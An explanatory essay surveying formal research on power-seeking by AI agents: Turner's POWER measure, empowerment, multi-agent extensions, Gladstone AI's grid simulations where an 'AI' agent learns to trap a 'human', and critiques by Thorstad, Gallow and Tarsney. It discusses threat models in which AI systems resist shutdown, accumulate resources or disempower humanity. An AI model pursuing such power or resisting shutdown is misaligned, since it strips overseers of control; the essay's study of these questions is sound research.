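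The two measures can differ because POWER is a mean. The hilltop greatly benefits the minority who like it best, while the detour delays everyone else by only one step. In the AXRP interview, Turner gave the example of someone who can teleport to every place on Earth except one. An upgrade that added the last place would increase that person's power, but they would have no reason to spend time on it unless they wanted to go there.

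This doesn't happen at a fork where each path leads to a separate set of final states and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. A perfectly patient agent then gets at least as much POWER from the larger set for most distributions, and that set is optimal at least as often. Turner and his co-authors think such forks are fairly common in environments where some actions are irreversible.

### Which goals go into the average?

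At Turner's 2020 talk, one listener objected that power seems to appear only under a particular distribution over goals. If the agent would want to be switched off under most of the goals in the average, the calculation will not favour staying on. Turner replied that he usually assumed either a distribution that presupposes as little as possible about the agent's goals or one that draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution. This avoids building in any information about which goals are reasonable. But writers on voting power had already found that knowing nothing can justify more than one average.

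The choice of reward distribution can matter even when the distribution treats all states alike. In the 2019 version, Turner gives an environment in which two actions are equally likely to be optimal when rewards are uniform. If high rewards are more common than low ones, so that the chance of a reward below x is x², one of the actions is optimal for about 54 per cent of goals when γ is 0.5. Rearranging the rewards among states can remove a bias towards particular states, but it can't determine how the rewards themselves are distributed.

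The tendency also depends on what the goals are about. Turner told AXRP that it disappears in a world without chance if goals can depend on the entire history of what an agent has done and seen, because for every goal that favours going left, another favours going right. It returns strongly if goals depend only on what the agent observes.

In the paper, goals are about which states the world is in. This is sensible for a castaway who cares where he lives, but it excludes goals such as keeping a promise, which depend on what someone said yesterday, unless the state records what was said. A modeller can add that record, but this increases the number of states and may change the count of options.

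### An ability, with other people in the background

Turner and his co-authors cite *Power and Technology* (2019), by the philosopher Faridun Sattarov, for their dispositional view of power. In his talk, Turner contrasted this view with accounts based on whether an agent's actions are necessary or sufficient to cause a range of outcomes.

Because the model has only one agent, a newcomer who gathers firewood for the castaway is part of the surroundings and has no POWER of his own. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when or why policies that seek POWER would disempower other agents. They conjecture that such policies would often do so by taking resources.

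Leaving out other people's control can produce strange results. TurnTrout imagined a captive facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot him. On most accounts of power-over, the soldiers have nearly complete power over him. Yet his average optimal value is probably high, because there may be some bizarre series of twitches that would incapacitate the soldiers as they watched. An optimal policy for any goal would begin with those twitches and then pursue the goal.

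The captive doesn't know the twitches, and he has no way to find them in time. Similarly, a person could choose the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say he has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the policy the agent would actually come up with if it had that goal.

The example has two branches. On the left, half of the possible actions lead to one final state and half to another. The right branch has three final states, but two of them each require one exact action out of ten to the power of ten billion. With uniform rewards and perfect patience, an agent that knows everything has POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that has only experimented at random will never have found the two rare actions. Its POWER is still 2/3 on the left but only 1/2 on the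 right, because it knows how to reach just one of the final states there.

This version also fits ordinary speech better when someone learns a skill. A castaway who learns to fish gains power, even if he could always have learned, because he can now do something he didn't know how to do before. If he were perfectly patient, learning to fish would not increase his standard POWER. But this version requires a description of how the agent chooses, which is much harder to obtain than a model of the world. When another listener at the talk asked how to tell which policies a person could find, TurnTrout suggested limiting the agent's experience and search time, but said he had no clean answer yet.

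The second version would correctly give the captive a low figure. But it would give an equally low figure to a man facing a dozen falling rocks, so it still doesn't measure anyone's control over the captive.

### POWER and empowerment

An older measure, empowerment, does not require a distribution of goals. It is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what the agent will observe n steps later. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about at that time. If the castaway could be in any of eight distinguishable places after n steps, he has three bits of empowerment, and if he could be in only one, he has none.

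Turner and colleagues object that the result can depend on an arbitrary choice of n. Suppose a ferryman alternates between a landing and either of two islands, and must move at every step. Starting from the landing, his empowerment is one bit when n is odd, because he may end on either island, and zero when n is even, because he always ends back at the landing. It keeps alternating between these values as n grows. His POWER from the landing, with uniform rewards, is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), the same as for the man with the sandbank, and approaches a definite limit as he becomes more patient.

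Empowerment can also fail to reflect control over what happens on the way. Suppose a traveller stops for lunch at one of two inns, then stays permanently at one of two others. In one country, each lunch inn has a road to both final inns. In another, each has a road to a different final inn, so his choice of lunch decides where he ends up. In both countries he can reach two places in one step and two in two steps, so his empowerment is one bit over either number of steps. But only in the first can he choose his lunch inn and his final inn independently. With uniform rewards and γ at 0.5, his POWER at the start is about 0.67 in the first country and 0.62 in the second.

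In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) says that POWER seems better than empowerment for quantifying an agent's power. His examples make a good case for this in Markov decision processes, where optimal value already accounts for timing. However, POWER requires choosing a discount rate and a distribution over goals instead of n. Turner also suggests that measuring control over whole paths could repair empowerment.

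### Agents that come from training

The theorems about what agents tend to do assume that agents follow optimal policies and can fully observe a world with a finite number of states. Real tasks are often only partly observable, and trained policies are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalise but caution that they have not proved that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad sets out five challenges for theorems of this kind and examines how far the theorems support the claim that AI may soon pose an existential risk.

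Turner's thesis extends the results beyond optimal agents to decision procedures that are "retargetable", which means roughly that changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. A castaway who takes the first good enough place he finds is not optimising, but he may still end up elsewhere if he changes what he counts as good enough. If most of the places are in the valley, most of these changes will send him there. The thesis also shows that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the amount of power at stake. As before, this counts possible settings and does not establish which of them a training process would produce.

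Turner later decided he had misunderstood what reward does in training. In the theorems, a reward function represents what an agent wants, but in reinforcement learning, the usual method of training such agents, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever processes inside the agent led to it. In 2022 he argued that the agent need not come to want the reward itself. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. This strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice trash and pick it up. The robot may eventually work out that the button causes the reward, but until then nothing has trained it to care about the button.

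People mostly don't travel across the world to take a drug they have never tried, because a reward they have never received has not shaped what they want. But if the drug would be rewarding enough, the optimal policy for their reward signal is to make the trip and take it. The mathematics of optimal policies therefore makes it easy to assume, wrongly, that people seek rewards they have never received.

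Turner originally made this argument about training methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without having it plan using a model of the world. In 2025 he added that he had overlooked the effect of first training a language model on large amounts of text. Such a model may already be able to think about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen those thoughts, though experiments are needed to show whether it does.

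If he is right, the optimal policies for randomly drawn reward functions are not a sample of the agents that training would create. Turner has since agreed with a critic who told him it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, and has written that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He still finds the theorems interesting when they are about an agent's internal goals.

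These doubts concern predictions of behaviour. The figure of 2/3 for the man with a cave and a hut does not depend on assumptions about training, because it measures what he could achieve across a range of goals, regardless of which goal he has or how he acquired it.

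## What happens to one agent's POWER when another's rises, 2021–2022

The man with a cave and a hut, A, has a POWER of 2/3 only if he can use the hut. If a second man, B, always moves in first and keeps it, A can stay only in the cave, and his POWER is 1/2. If B sleeps on the beach instead, A's POWER is 2/3.

A single-agent model can include B as long as his habits don't change. His habits, like the surf, then set the probabilities with which A's actions lead from one state to the next. But whether B wants the hut may depend on his goals, and he may stay away if he expects to find A there. Until someone specifies what B will do, A's optimal value is undefined, and so is the average that defines A's POWER.

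### Taking the others' behaviour as given

Turner at first thought that an agent's power among others might be its ability to get its way despite their best efforts to stop it. Calculating this would mean assuming that, whatever the agent's goal, the others do what hurts that goal most. He decided this wasn't quite right and later worked out a different definition with Jacob Stavrianos, whom he was mentoring. Their definition, published under their usernames in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021), takes the other players' behaviour as given and measures how well a player could do in response.

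The rejected version measures how well A can do in the worst case. It gives the same score to a man whose neighbours bring him fish and a man whose neighbours steal his, if both sets of neighbours are equally able to steal. Pettit might have seen some merit in this, since it scores a kind master's slave as low as a cruel master's. Under the definition Turner and Stavrianos adopted, the kind master's slave has as much POWER as a free man with the same opportunities, because his master's actual policy is to leave him alone.

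Their model is a Bayesian game. Chance first gives each player a type, which stands for a goal. Everyone knows how likely each combination of types is, but each player learns only his own. The players then act once, at the same time, and each receives a reward that depends on his own type and on what everybody did. A strategy states what a player would do for each type he might have, and it may involve tossing a coin. If σ is the full list of strategies, player i's POWER is

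POWER(i, σ) = E[maxₐ f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)].

Here t is the player's type, a is an action, σ₋ᵢ is the list of the other players' strategies, and f is the player's expected reward. The formula takes the expected reward from the best action against those strategies for each goal the player might have, then averages these rewards over the goals. The others' strategies take the place of the current state in the single-agent formula.

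A player's own strategy doesn't affect his POWER, because the formula uses the best he could do, not what he would do. But the formula does require knowing every other player's strategy. A reader of the post, adamShimi, pointed out that inferring those strategies is a new and difficult problem, which the worst-case version avoids. POWER also doesn't measure a player's effect on others. *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, a note that grew out of the same investigation, proposes a companion measure of how much a player affects an outcome.

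### Hiding a fish

Suppose the fisherman hides a fish each night in one of two caves, and the newcomer has time to search only one. Whoever ends up with the fish gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0. Each man has one goal, so there is no need to average over goals.

| Fisherman hides it | Newcomer searches | Fisherman's POWER | Newcomer's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By coin toss | By coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
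| Always in the north cave | By coin toss | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Always in the north cave | Always the north cave | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, the newcomer finds the fish half the time, but he could find it every night by always going north, so his POWER is 1. In the third row, he goes north every night and the fisherman loses every fish. The fisherman could keep them all by switching to the south cave, so his POWER is also 1.

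This game is constant-sum because the two rewards always add up to 1. For any game whose rewards always add up to a constant c, midco and TurnTrout prove that the players' POWERs add up to at least c. The total is exactly c if and only if the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player could do better by changing only his own strategy. In the table, only the first row is an equilibrium.

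A player's POWER is what he would get on average from his best responses, so it can't be less than what he actually gets on average. The players' actual rewards add up to c, so their POWERs add up to c or more. The two totals are equal if no player could improve on his strategy. Otherwise, the reward a player misses counts twice: in his own POWER, because he could still get it, and in what the others can get because of his mistake.

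The theorem shows how one player can lose POWER when another gains an option. Suppose the fisherman discovers a third cave. At equilibrium, both men choose among the three at random, and the fisherman keeps the fish two nights out of three. His POWER rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the newcomer's falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The rejected worst-case definition would give the same figures here, because a newcomer who wants the fish is already doing the fisherman as much harm as he can. The two definitions give different figures when the other players are not enemies.

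One reader, adamShimi, at first found the result obvious, but changed his mind after Turner explained that he himself had expected the POWERs to add up to c whatever the players did. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, objected that total POWER is higher when everybody plays worse, and proposed measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner answered that this would make a sum that varies look constant. The third row partly supports both Kokotajlo and Turner. Each man could have every fish, given what the other is doing, so both figures are correct. But they could not both have every fish, so the total of 2 does not measure anything the men have between them.

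The post also suggests that players' collective POWER tends to fall as their strategies improve. The theorem doesn't guarantee a fall at each step; the total is certain to be at its lowest only when no player can improve any further. Between the second and third rows, the newcomer's play improves, since he now gets the fish every night. But he also becomes predictable, which doubles the fisherman's POWER and raises the total from 3/2 to 2.

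### Enemies, friends and everyone else

The theorem requires the players' rewards to add up to c for every combination of goals they might have, as well as every combination of actions. Suppose the newcomer might want either fish or firewood, while the fisherman wants fish in both cases. A change in the newcomer's goal alone would then change the sum. The two players' goals can vary only if they vary together, so that each man always wants the opposite of what the other wants. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to people whose goals differ but aren't directly opposed.

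Stavrianos nevertheless saw in it a more general principle, which he called power-scarcity: in games with several agents, one player's gain in POWER tends to reduce another's. When a reader asked whether this holds outside constant-sum games, he replied that it was a conjecture and that he and Turner had proved only limiting cases.

The opposite extreme is a game in which all players receive the same reward. The post says that the total POWER in such games is probably as high as it could be, but that can't be true for every set of strategies. Suppose two friends lose sight of each other on the island and want to meet. Meeting at the hut is worth 1 to each, meeting at the cave is worth 1/2, and missing each other is worth nothing. If both go to the cave, neither can gain by going to the hut alone, so each has a POWER of 1/2, although both would have had 1 if they had met at the hut.

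A follow-up from the same project, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, offers a way to distinguish the friends' problem from the fisherman's. It compares three totals: what the players actually get, the most they could get together, and what they would get if each could have his best outcome at the same time. For the friends at the cave, these are 1, 2 and 2, so they lack coordination. For the two men and the fish, the totals are 1, 1 and 2. They already get the most they can together, but they want incompatible things. The follow-up uses the gap between the second and third totals to measure how far players' goals conflict, but leaves open how that measure relates to the scarcity of POWER.

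Turner's later doubts about treating reward functions as goals apply here too, and his copy of the original post now opens with a warning about it.

### A "human" and an "AI" on a grid

Many pairs of agents are neither enemies nor perfect allies. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied such pairs in computer simulations while working at Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded. Two agents, representing a human and a powerful AI system, move around the same grid. At each step, both simultaneously choose to stay put or move to a neighbouring cell.

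Because this game goes on for many steps, one also has to say how each agent responds to the other over time. Assuming an equilibrium doesn't settle this, since a game can have several equilibria that give the agents different values. The experiments avoid the problem by having the agents learn in a fixed order:

1. The experimenters draw two reward functions, one for each agent.
2. The human agent learns the best policy for its rewards while the AI agent moves at random.
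3. The experimenters freeze the human's policy, and the AI agent learns its best response to it.
4. They calculate how much each agent can then expect from every starting position.

Averaging the results over many pairs of reward functions gives each agent's POWER at each position. The reason for the order is that a powerful AI system might learn much faster than people, just as people learn much faster than evolution changes their surroundings. To the AI, the human would then seem to be standing still.

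The two figures therefore measure different things. The AI's POWER comes from its best response to the human, while the human's comes from a policy learned against an AI that moved at random. That policy may no longer be the best one, and in this respect the human's figure resembles Turner's second version of POWER.

The experimenters varied how closely the agents' goals agreed by choosing a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, both agents received the same reward function, and otherwise each received its own, drawn independently. The correlation between their rewards is therefore β. The experimenters then calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions and took the correlation across all the pairs. This POWER correlation is positive if positions that are good for one agent tend to be good for the other, and negative if they tend to be bad for it.

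On a three-by-three grid, the human and the AI can occupy 9 × 9 = 81 pairs of positions. When their goals were identical, their POWERs were too, so the correlation was 1. The human had slightly more POWER with the AI in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914). Because the AI shared the human's goals and had learned to respond to the human, the AI's freedom of movement was worth more to the human than the human's own.

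When the goals were unrelated, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5. The human still had more POWER in the centre, but its POWER now fell when the AI had more places to go. Harris and his co-author call this pattern instrumental misalignment by default. It disappeared only when β reached about 0.2, so on this grid the goals had to agree somewhat before the two agents stopped tending to value opposite positions.

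The figure of 0.2 depends on how the experimenters mixed the goals. At any β, an agent's POWER is a weighted average of its POWER with identical goals and its POWER with unrelated ones. Correlation can also be a poor guide to whether two goals are compatible. An AI and a human might agree about nearly every state, but the AI's favourite state could be the human's worst. The AI would then head for that state despite the high correlation.

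### Why unrelated goals can still conflict

These agents have unrelated goals, and on the small grid they can occupy the same cell, so it is not obvious why they should get in each other's way. Harris and simonsdsuo explain in a footnote that they drew a reward for each pair of positions rather than for each cell, so each agent's reward depends on where the other one is. Whenever the AI moves, the human faces an entirely new set of rewards. For example, the human may value the north-east corner highly while the AI is in the south, and hardly at all once the AI has moved west.

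A calculation for two agents that care only about the next step shows how this leads to conflict. Suppose all rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the human can go to either of two cells. If the AI has to stay where it is, the human knows what each cell will be worth and takes the better one, so its POWER is 2/3. If the AI can also go to either of two cells, the human's reward in each cell depends on what the AI does. The human doesn't know the AI's goal, so it can only choose the cell with the better average reward, and its POWER falls to 37/60, or about 0.62.

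The AI has learned the human's policy, so it knows where the human will be. Its POWER is 1/2 if it has to stay put and 2/3 if it can choose between two cells, however many the human has. An extra option for the AI therefore raises its own POWER and lowers the human's, while an extra option for the human doesn't change the AI's POWER. Similarly, in the experiments, the human's POWER fell when the AI had more options, but the AI's hardly depended on where the human was.

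If each agent had cared only about its own cell, and they could still pass through each other, neither agent's POWER would have depended on the other's position, and the correlation across all pairs of positions would have been exactly zero. "Unrelated goals" in these experiments means that knowing one agent's goal doesn't help you predict the other's, though the goals can still concern the same things.

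This design is extreme because every step the AI takes changes all of the human's rewards at once. It is not absurd, since people do sometimes care where others are and what they are doing. But a neighbour who moves his radio to another room doesn't usually change how much you like your own kitchen, your bed and the view.

The order of learning also favours the AI, because the human agent cannot respond to what the AI has learned. If it could, it would do at least as well against the AI's current policy as it does now, though the AI might then adapt again. In early tests, a human agent that had learned alongside a predictable AI tended to be easier to exploit than one that had learned alongside an AI that acted randomly.

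### Blocking the corridor

The experimenters next used a maze with 31 cells, where they could also forbid the agents to occupy the same cell. The goals were unrelated throughout. The correlations between the two agents' POWERs were:

| | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

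The new rule reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. Before it, the human had more POWER when the AI was beside it in a corridor (0.680) than when the AI was slightly further away at a junction with more exits (0.653). Under the rule, an AI in the next cell blocks the human's way, and the figures became 0.640 and 0.651. Both agents were now worse off close together, so they shared at least one preference.

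These figures also show that a strong correlation can accompany a small change in POWER. When the two agents could share a cell, moving the AI to the junction lowered the human's POWER by 0.027, or about 4 per cent. A correlation of −0.54 indicates how consistently the two agents' POWERs move in opposite directions, not how much either loses.

For far-sighted agents, the rule made the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, where the AI can trap the human by standing at the entrance. The AI's POWER was highest in positions from which it could do this, and the human's was much lower in the two cells where the AI could trap it. The pattern appeared fairly abruptly when γ rose above about 0.9, because blocking the corridor means giving up some reward now for more later.

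This is the closest these experiments come to power-over. One agent can decide where another may go, and this ability contributes to its POWER. But the AI has to stand at the entrance to keep the human in, so it can't go elsewhere while doing so. As Harris told a reader, the AI valued being able to trap the human but preferred to keep its own options open.

The reader had asked about a car buyer and a seller who would each accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000. If the buyer publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000, the seller's best response is to accept that price, so the buyer gains by giving up options. In a Markov decision process with one agent, losing an option can never raise optimal value, because no other agent can respond to the loss. Harris answered that whether giving up options helps depends on the situation. In a similar case, a driver in a game of chicken tears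 off his steering wheel to make the other driver swerve. Turner had set that case aside as beyond the scope of his work with Stavrianos.

Harris and his co-author describe their findings as existence proofs based on examples, not as a systematic study. They think conflict between agents with unrelated goals will prove common, but say they could be wrong. They also note that real-world rewards are often concentrated in a few states, whereas theirs were spread evenly. Gladstone AI released its code as POWERplay so that others could vary these choices.

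### When the number of options can grow

The reader who asked Stavrianos about games that are not constant-sum also said that in real life, new ideas can open up options that nobody had before. The theorem does not include this possibility, and neither do the grid experiments, where no agent can build a new corridor in the maze.

A simple example, not taken from this literature, shows what difference it makes. A and B each have one place where they can always stay. Each token a person holds opens one more place, one step away, where only he can stay. The places' rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and each person cares only about where he ends up. Someone with k tokens can choose among k + 1 places, so his POWER is (k + 1)/(k + 2).

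| Tokens in the world | A's tokens | B's tokens | A's POWER | B's POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 6/7 | 4/5 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 7/8 | 3/4 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 8/9 | 2/3 |

With only four tokens, A can get more only if B gets fewer, but their POWERs don't have a constant sum. If A takes both of B's tokens, A's POWER rises by 1/12 and B's falls by 1/4, so the total drops from 3/2 to 4/3. A fixed stock of resources therefore doesn't guarantee the constant-sum theorem's condition, which concerns the players' final payoffs.

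Now suppose the stock grows from four tokens to eight. If A ends up with five and B with three, both have more POWER than they started with, although A has gained more. If A keeps all four new tokens, B still has the two he began with. If A ends up with seven, B has only one, although the total has doubled. B is worse off in that case because A took one of his original tokens; A's making new ones never harms him in this example. As in Parsons's account of political power, growth in the total doesn't determine who benefits.

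Each additional token, like any extra place to stay, adds less POWER than the one before. If A has seven tokens and takes B's last one, A's POWER rises from 8/9 to 9/10, a gain of 1/90, while B's falls from 2/3 to 1/2, a loss of 1/6, which is fifteen times as large.

If A strictly maximises his own POWER, he will take B's token whenever doing so has no downside for him, because he gains 1/90 and B's loss doesn't count. Diminishing returns make a difference only if taking the token has some downside. For instance, if a failed attempt would lose A all seven of his own tokens, the attempt is a bad idea when the chance of failure is above 1 in 36. Making a ninth token would also raise A's POWER by exactly as much as taking B's, so A will leave B's alone if making one has the smaller downside.

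An agent that already knows its goal will want to take B's last token less often. The place that token opens is better than A's other eight places for only one goal in nine. If A has such a goal, it would gain 1/10 on average by taking the token, and B would still lose 1/6 of POWER.

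## Why keeping options open does not by itself mean dominating anyone, 2020–2026

Taking B's last token and making a new one are equally good for an agent that strictly maximises its own POWER, if neither has a downside. So even if agents tend to seek POWER, they won't necessarily do so at other people's expense.

### Theorems and conjecture

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that "thinking does not imply subjugating", and others suggested that intelligent machines would find it useful to cooperate. In his 2019 paper, Turner replied that reasonable interpretations of his theorems contradicted both positions. This went beyond what he had proved. The theorems show that, under certain conditions, more goals favour the action that leaves more futures open. He left settings with several agents to future work, and an agent alone in its environment can keep its options open without subjugating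 anyone.

An early version of the paper claimed as a theorem that farsighted optimal agents will usually acquire resources. By 2021, Turner and his co-authors presented this only as a conjecture. They expected very patient optimal policies to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but admitted that they did not yet formally understand when this would happen.

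In experiments on empowerment in games, a program that minimised a human player's empowerment behaved like an enemy, while programs that maximised it were helpful. But the programmers had made changing the player's empowerment the goal in both cases, so the experiments don't show how a program pursuing some other goal would treat people.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

In 2020, Turner gave an informal argument for expecting harm to others. Suppose you have built a settlement, and a man seizes it, fortifies it and hires guards to keep you out. He can now farm the land, trade its produce, or leave and let you back in, while you can do almost nothing with it. Turner calls an event a catastrophe for someone if it destroys their ability to get what they want. It is an objective catastrophe if it does this to many agents with different goals, as an asteroid strike would.

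His catastrophic convergence conjecture is that goals not aligned with human ones tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because of incentives to seek power. The argument for it is roughly as follows. Most agents want control over the future because they would like it to differ from what would happen without them. Few possible goals include concern for other people, so agents with unrelated goals end up competing for the same resources and eventually get in each other's way. People can usually make something good of the future as long as they keep their energy, time and resources, so the main danger to them is losing control of it. An agent that bears them no ill will has a reason to take that control only if doing so helps it reach its own goal.

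Turner allowed for exceptions. An agent whose goal is best served by doing nothing is harmless, even though it is not aligned with people. An agent that wants to hurt people for its own sake would be catastrophic even without a motive to gain power. An AI system that mismanaged a power grid might set off a nuclear war by mistake.

A reader objected that Turner's wording did not match his meaning. People teleported to the moon would die because of a lack of oxygen, but they would not necessarily survive if they had some. The reader took Turner to mean that when an agent without malice has a catastrophic optimal policy, power-seeking is the cause. Even if this is true, power-seeking may rarely lead to catastrophe.

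Turner also asked why everyone can't be king, and imagined two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for having power. They have the same goal only in the sense that two people who each want all the coffee do. Ogre could achieve more of its possible goals if Giant weren't using resources, so it can still gain power by dethroning Giant. Turner thought the reasoning also applies to agents that want power only as a means, because they usually compete for resources in the same way. Whether they do depends on what they need and how else they could get it.

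### Three ways to gain a third place

A small example, again not from the literature, separates A's gain from B's loss. A and B each have two places where they can settle. As before, rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and each man cares only about where he himself ends up, so both have a POWER of 2/3. A then gains a third place, in one of three ways:

| How A gains a third place | A's POWER | B's POWER | Total |
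|---|---|---|---|
| He moves into an empty room | 3/4 | 2/3 | 17/12 |
| He takes over one of B's two places | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/4 |
| He builds a place that both can use | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/2 |

The theorems about options apply in the same way to all three cases, because in each one A keeps his old options and adds one more. A prediction that A would seek POWER would be correct in every row, but B loses as a result only in the second.

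If A has time to take only one of these places and all three are equally easy to take, he will choose the one he likes best, which will be B's for one goal in three. But if he has time for all three and taking B's place has no downside, a maximiser of POWER will take B's as well, since a fifth place raises his POWER from 4/5 to 5/6. The empty room makes it less urgent for A to rob B, but doesn't give him a reason not to.

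A might have a reason to hold back if B could resist, or if A cared about B at all. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The weight needed depends on what A already has. With two places, A gains 1/12 by taking one of B's, while B loses 1/6, so A will hold back only if he counts B's POWER at more than half of his own. With nine places, A would gain only 1/110, and a weight of 6 per cent would be enough. But the comparison with states is less reassuring than it looks, because states also leave each other alone for fear of what would happen if they attacked.

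### Does command over people add to POWER?

Suppose instead that A still has only two places to stand, but can tell B which of B's two places to stand in. If A cares only about where he ends up, his POWER stays at 2/3.

But A's goals might also concern where B stands, as they did in the grid experiments. Each of the four combinations of their positions then has its own reward. If B stays where he is, A can choose between two of them and has a POWER of 2/3. Commanding B lets A choose among all four, which raises A's POWER to 4/5. If B's goals are independent of A's and concern only B's own position, B's average reward falls to 1/2 when A uses this command, because A now chooses for him.

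The same command over B is therefore worth 2/15 or nothing to A, depending on which goals go into the average. Values in between are also possible. If nine tenths of A's reward depends on his own place and one tenth on B's, and the two parts are drawn separately, command over B adds 1/60.

Including goals about B in the average makes command over him count towards A's POWER, but only in the way that control over any movable object does. The average should arguably include such goals, since B's position is a fact about the world. In a Markov decision process, this happens automatically if the modeller includes B's position in the description of each state and gives every state an independent reward. Including goals about B raises A's POWER from 2/3 to 4/5, but it would rise by the same amount if A could instead put a pebble in either of two spots and his goals concerned where it lay.

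When A doesn't care where B stands, commanding B is worthless to A only because B can neither help him nor get in his way. If B knew how to build, A could order him to build a third place, which would raise A's POWER to 3/4. A's POWER would rise just as much if B agreed to build it in return for something A didn't need. To predict that A will give orders, we need a reason why he would do better by commanding B than by trading with him.

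### Fewer people, fewer options

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study how a hypothetical superintelligent agent, Sia, would behave if her desires were selected at random. He found that she would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. The last bias resembles the tendency to keep options open. But as Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering people by taking away their ability to act might close options for her, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

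In the example of command, if A's goals concern B's position and A drives B off the island for good, the four combinations shrink to two and A's POWER falls from 4/5 back to 2/3. So A has a reason not to get rid of B, but this argument gives him no reason to free B, because all four combinations became available through A's orders to B. Ruling B may also close some options, since A can't order B to be his friend by choice, and B might have invented something if left to himself. Whether these losses outweigh the gains depends on how many of A's possible goals require a free B.

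Gallow also stresses that the biases may be small. He calls Sia biased towards a choice whenever she makes it with a probability greater than 1/N, where N is the number of available choices. If she has 1,000 choices and makes one of them with probability 2/1,000, she is biased towards it but will almost certainly do something else. He concludes that one should give a very low probability to her taking steps to eliminate other agents.

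This depends on how one counts the choices. If 900 of the 1,000 involved pushing people aside in some way, an unbiased agent would do so nine times out of ten. One critic objected instead that Gallow's models include no actions resembling the usual examples of convergent means, such as acquiring resources, and that his results therefore don't show that Sia would be unlikely to acquire them.

### How much power would an agent want?

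Thorstad's own objection is partly about degree. Few people who want money would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe depends on what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He means that people would lose control of their future, a much greater loss than B's loss of one of two places.

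Thorstad thinks the theorems instead suggest that an agent which already had the goal of dominating people would resist being switched off. This matters because people could otherwise stop the agent by switching it off, but it doesn't show that agents are likely to have such goals in the first place. Thorstad calls replacing one claim with the other "premise shifting". The conjecture about accumulating resources would fill the gap if it were true and the amounts were large enough, but the proofs don't establish either.

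He also questions whether one can predict behaviour by counting states. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states, and the agent could otherwise settle in either of two rooms, then with uniform rewards and perfect patience it will prefer Dreamland for 98 per cent of goals. The argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown would then imply that most agents prefer to enter Dreamland and stay there harmlessly for ever.

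If agents would choose a path just because it offers 98 ways of counting sheep, the danger is easy to avoid. But a sensible agent would see little difference between those 98 ways and being switched off, and adding states to a model doesn't make the differences between them matter to a real system. The number of states therefore seems a poor guide to what agents will do. Similarly, command over B gives A more to choose from only if A's goals distinguish between B's positions.

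Thorstad's last challenge is to the claim that most rearrangements of a goal favour seeking power. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values helping more. One of the two ways to assign his values to these acts favours robbery. If he could also blackmail or murder her, helping would come first in only 6 of the 24 arrangements, so three quarters would favour a crime. But adding crimes to the list doesn't make a decent person any more likely to commit one, because the values he learned growing up were not assigned at random.

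This is a good objection to treating the proportion of rearrangements as a probability, but it doesn't show that training will give machines decent values. Thorstad thinks training will probably do better than the pessimists fear, because language models already understand a good deal about morality. Slight misalignment, such as caring a little too much about whether people drink green tea, would not lead an agent to sacrifice humanity. He also asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave moral reasons. That is weak evidence, because the worry is about goals produced by training, not goals given in a question, and because a system may describe one course of action and take another.

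### Power that has no natural ranking

Tarsney uses a more general model, in which an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. The agent has more power if it can choose from a wider set of probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose one path offers every distribution that a second path offers, and some others too. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to take the first path, if it tosses a coin when the two are equally good. This supports the idea that power is widely useful. But most real choices involve trade-offs, so neither path includes everything the other offers.

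He proves that no complete ranking by power can avoid this problem. His proof uses a pair of options like those in the following example. A castaway's raft will drift to one of four islands, and the castaway can take either a pole or a sail. With the pole, he can rule out any one island, leaving a 1/3 chance of reaching each of the others. With the sail, he can raise the chance of reaching one island to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance for each of the other three.

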